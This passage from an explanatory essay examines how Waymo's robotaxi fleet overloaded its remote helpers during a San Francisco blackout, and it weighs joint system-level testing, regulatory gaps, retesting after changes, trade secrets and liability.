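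Flooded streets have since caused trouble too. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck at them and held up traffic, and the company paused its San Francisco service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later, Waymo and the mayor announced another pause before storms arrived, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Planning a pause together is an improvement on the night of the blackout, when the mayor had to contact Waymo directly because dispatchers could not get through.

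### Who could have tested the whole

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a useful way to divide the problem. Their report for the Australian government sorts systems of AI agents into three tiers by who governs them:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can impose any test it likes.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
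- In *open environments*, no central authority governs the agents, and any common standards are voluntary.

The report is about agents built on language models, and Reid and colleagues do not claim that it applies to other kinds, but its tiers fit the blackout quite well. Waymo controlled both the cars and the helpers, so the overload fell under singular governance. The company could have simulated a blackout across the whole fleet and sent the resulting requests to its helpers without asking anyone's permission.

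Reid and colleagues call this situation *oversight saturation* and describe controls for it. An organisation sets a maximum workload for each human reviewer and tracks how long requests wait. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. It also tests the reviewers by feeding known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch. Slowing the agents down is safe when they process insurance claims, but a robotaxi that slows down may block a street. A fleet operator would therefore need to pause new trips before the queue forms.

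Testing how stopped cars affect ambulances is a federated problem, because no single organisation has all the necessary information.

| Party | What a joint test would need from it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | How often cars ask for help in each condition, number of helpers, time per request | Trade secrets |
| Power utility | Which districts can lose power together, and for how long | Security of the grid |
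| City transport agency | Signal locations, bus routes, plans for directing traffic by hand | Staff time |
| Emergency services | Call volumes, routes, messages that close off an area | Staff time, privacy |
| State regulators | Authority to require participation, and a standard for passing | Divided responsibilities |

A mobile operator can profile its vendors' applications in its own sandbox, and aviation regulators can refuse to approve a collision avoidance system until someone has tested it with other systems. San Francisco had no equivalent. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use California's roads, while the Public Utilities Commission concentrates on passenger service. The commission anticipated part of the problem in August 2023, when it asked Waymo and its rival Cruise how often their cars stopped unexpectedly and how remote operators dealt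 with emergencies (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023).

The division of responsibilities mattered again in 2026, when Waymo applied to expand its service. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff found the objection outside the scope of their review, because the DMV handles road safety and a separate proceeding covers broader policy. Staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and they approved the expansion after it described its procedures. The transit agency had identified an interaction that needed testing, but this process gave it no way to request a test.

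The DMV has since set some requirements for the system as a whole. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and the cars must leave within two minutes (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Testers can use these limits as clear pass/fail criteria. The limits also make the shared fallback a bigger concern, because a car in a 40-minute queue for a helper could meet the two-minute limit only by leaving unaided.

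### Choosing tests for the whole system

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) extends the "Vee" model, a standard engineering method. In the Vee model, engineers write requirements and plan tests from the whole system down to its parts, then build and test from the parts back up. The framework adds tests during operation, and events such as an update, a fault or an attack can trigger them. The results feed back into the system in service and the design of the next version.

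They recommend testing components exhaustively, because those tests need few resources, and running fewer but more realistic tests on the whole system. To choose the whole-system tests, testers can use a *covering array*, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two conditions, or any three. Suppose ten conditions can each be on or off, such as a wide power cut, a large fleet, a shortage of helpers and a fire nearby. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. Covering every combination of settings for any two conditions takes only six runs, and for any three it takes 12.

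The choice between pairs and threes matters because the overload in the queueing illustration needs a wide outage, a large fleet and a small team of helpers all at once. A list that covers only pairs could miss that combination. A covering array also tests only conditions that testers have thought to include.

Lanus and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary network of satellites and have not shown that it works in practice. They leave open whether tests of the parts can predict whether the whole will succeed. Their satellites report to one central controller, so the framework does not address owners who refuse to take part.

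Cavalcante and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from eleven years of workshops on software for systems of systems. They point out that mainstream software engineering assumes a known set of parts and a well-defined environment, and a system of systems has neither. San Francisco expects several more robotaxi companies, so a test with Waymo's cars alone would soon be incomplete.

These three publications address different questions, and a city could use them together. Reid and colleagues' tiers help identify who must take part, Lanus and colleagues' framework helps decide what to test and when, and Cavalcante and colleagues' review gives reason to expect that the participants will change. Reid and colleagues' advice is the most relevant to the San Francisco failure, because they treat human attention as a limited resource. They also recommend breaking the links between agents, for example by delaying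 replies. Simulating a 20-minute delay in every helper's reply would probably have exposed the problem.

### Exercises, simulators and incident reports

San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, and to make the companies test those plans with the city if it asks. A *tabletop exercise*, in which the people responsible talk through an imagined emergency, is cheap and could have shown that one hotline was not enough. There had already been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called that hotline five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

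A tabletop exercise, though, relies on what participants believe the cars will do, and few people would have guessed how quickly requests would pile up. An exercise on real streets tests the actual cars and radios, but it can't reproduce the scale of the blackout. Nobody can black out a third of a city for practice, and an exercise with a dozen cars would not overload the helpers.

A shared simulator could reproduce the scale of the blackout. Waymo would connect its driving software or a statistical model of its requests, and the city would add signals, bus routes and emergency calls. The simulator could mislead testers if its assumptions were unrealistic. For example, if it assumed that helpers always reply within a minute, it would show traffic flowing normally. Testers would need to measure reply times in exercises and use them in the simulator.

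Incident reports can correct both. The city wants the number, duration and location of stops so planners can see, for example, whether cars tend to stall near fire stations. Reid and colleagues note that such data are scarce for AI agents in general. Public databases mostly contain failures that caused visible harm, and companies don't disclose the failures they catch internally.

SFCTA and a neighbouring county's transportation authority plan to use a federal grant to develop communication protocols and emergency plans with Waymo and city agencies.

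### Retesting after one party's change

A joint test covers only the versions that took part in it. In the illustration, suppose a software update made each car ask for help every hour on normal days instead of every two hours. Tests of one car might show a small gain in safety, but the fleet would make about 13 requests a minute, more than the helpers could handle, and the queue would grow to 200 cars on an ordinary afternoon. Cutting the team from ten helpers to six would also create a lasting queue, even with no change to the software.

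Testers therefore have to retest when the whole system changes, not just when a company releases new software. Waymo's confirmation rule became risky because the fleet grew, so San Francisco's agencies want companies to update their emergency plans whenever they expand their fleets or service areas. A new robotaxi company or a new dispatch procedure could also be a reason to retest.

Repeating a full exercise after every change would be impractical. Waymo could instead make two promises, similar to those used between robot teams. Its cars would ask for help no more than a stated number of times an hour in a blackout, and they would be able to leave a closed area without a helper. After each update, Waymo would run the new software on recorded data from 20 December to check both promises. The city would need to take part again only if one of them no longer held or if its own plans had changed.

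Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because its cars had driven into closed ramps and construction zones. It made corrective changes and resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and six days later the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the bar will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The public record does not show how Waymo had tested its earlier changes. A retest that only replayed the original incidents would be too easy to pass, so the new evidence should include tests in construction zones that the developers have not seen.

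### Cost, trade secrets and liability

The most obvious objection to such exercises is that they take firefighters and dispatchers away from their work, and a small company may struggle to pay for them. San Francisco's agencies propose requirements that grow with the size of the fleet, which would spare newcomers the largest tests. A lack of testing also burdens the public. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) cites city data, obtained by the magazine Fast Company, showing that calls to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

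Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to release its stop figures. Waymo published them three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential. San Francisco replies that stops on public roads are a public matter, and it wants an early ruling because ride-hailing companies have fought over similar claims for more than a decade.

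The two sides' needs are partly compatible. The city can plan for stopped cars without knowing how the driving software works. Waymo could supply a sealed program, as the makers of ACAS X did, or give its staffing figures to a regulator in confidence. But if it shared only a pass or fail result, nobody else could check whether the test was realistic.

Fear of liability might also discourage joint tests. If a test reveals a danger and an ambulance is later delayed, each participant may have to explain why it did nothing, so lawyers might prefer not to know about the danger. Assigning responsibility afterwards is also difficult. San Francisco's agencies admit that they often cannot separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout, and they argue that preparing for the next emergency matters more than settling who caused what in the last one. Reid and colleagues suggest naming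 in advance the person or organisation responsible for each part of a system. For a blackout, that could mean agreeing who decides to pause the fleet, who moves a stopped car and who pays.

Waymo says the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needs to address in its current proceeding, because its cars handled most dark signals correctly and it has made improvements. It also opposes a local veto over driverless services, arguing that this would create a patchwork of rules. That is a fair objection to requiring approval from every city, but a single statewide test requirement would avoid the problem. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the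 company can handle an earthquake. Koopman's case is stronger than Waymo's, because an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disrupt phone networks together, and Waymo's repair for dark signals addresses only the first.
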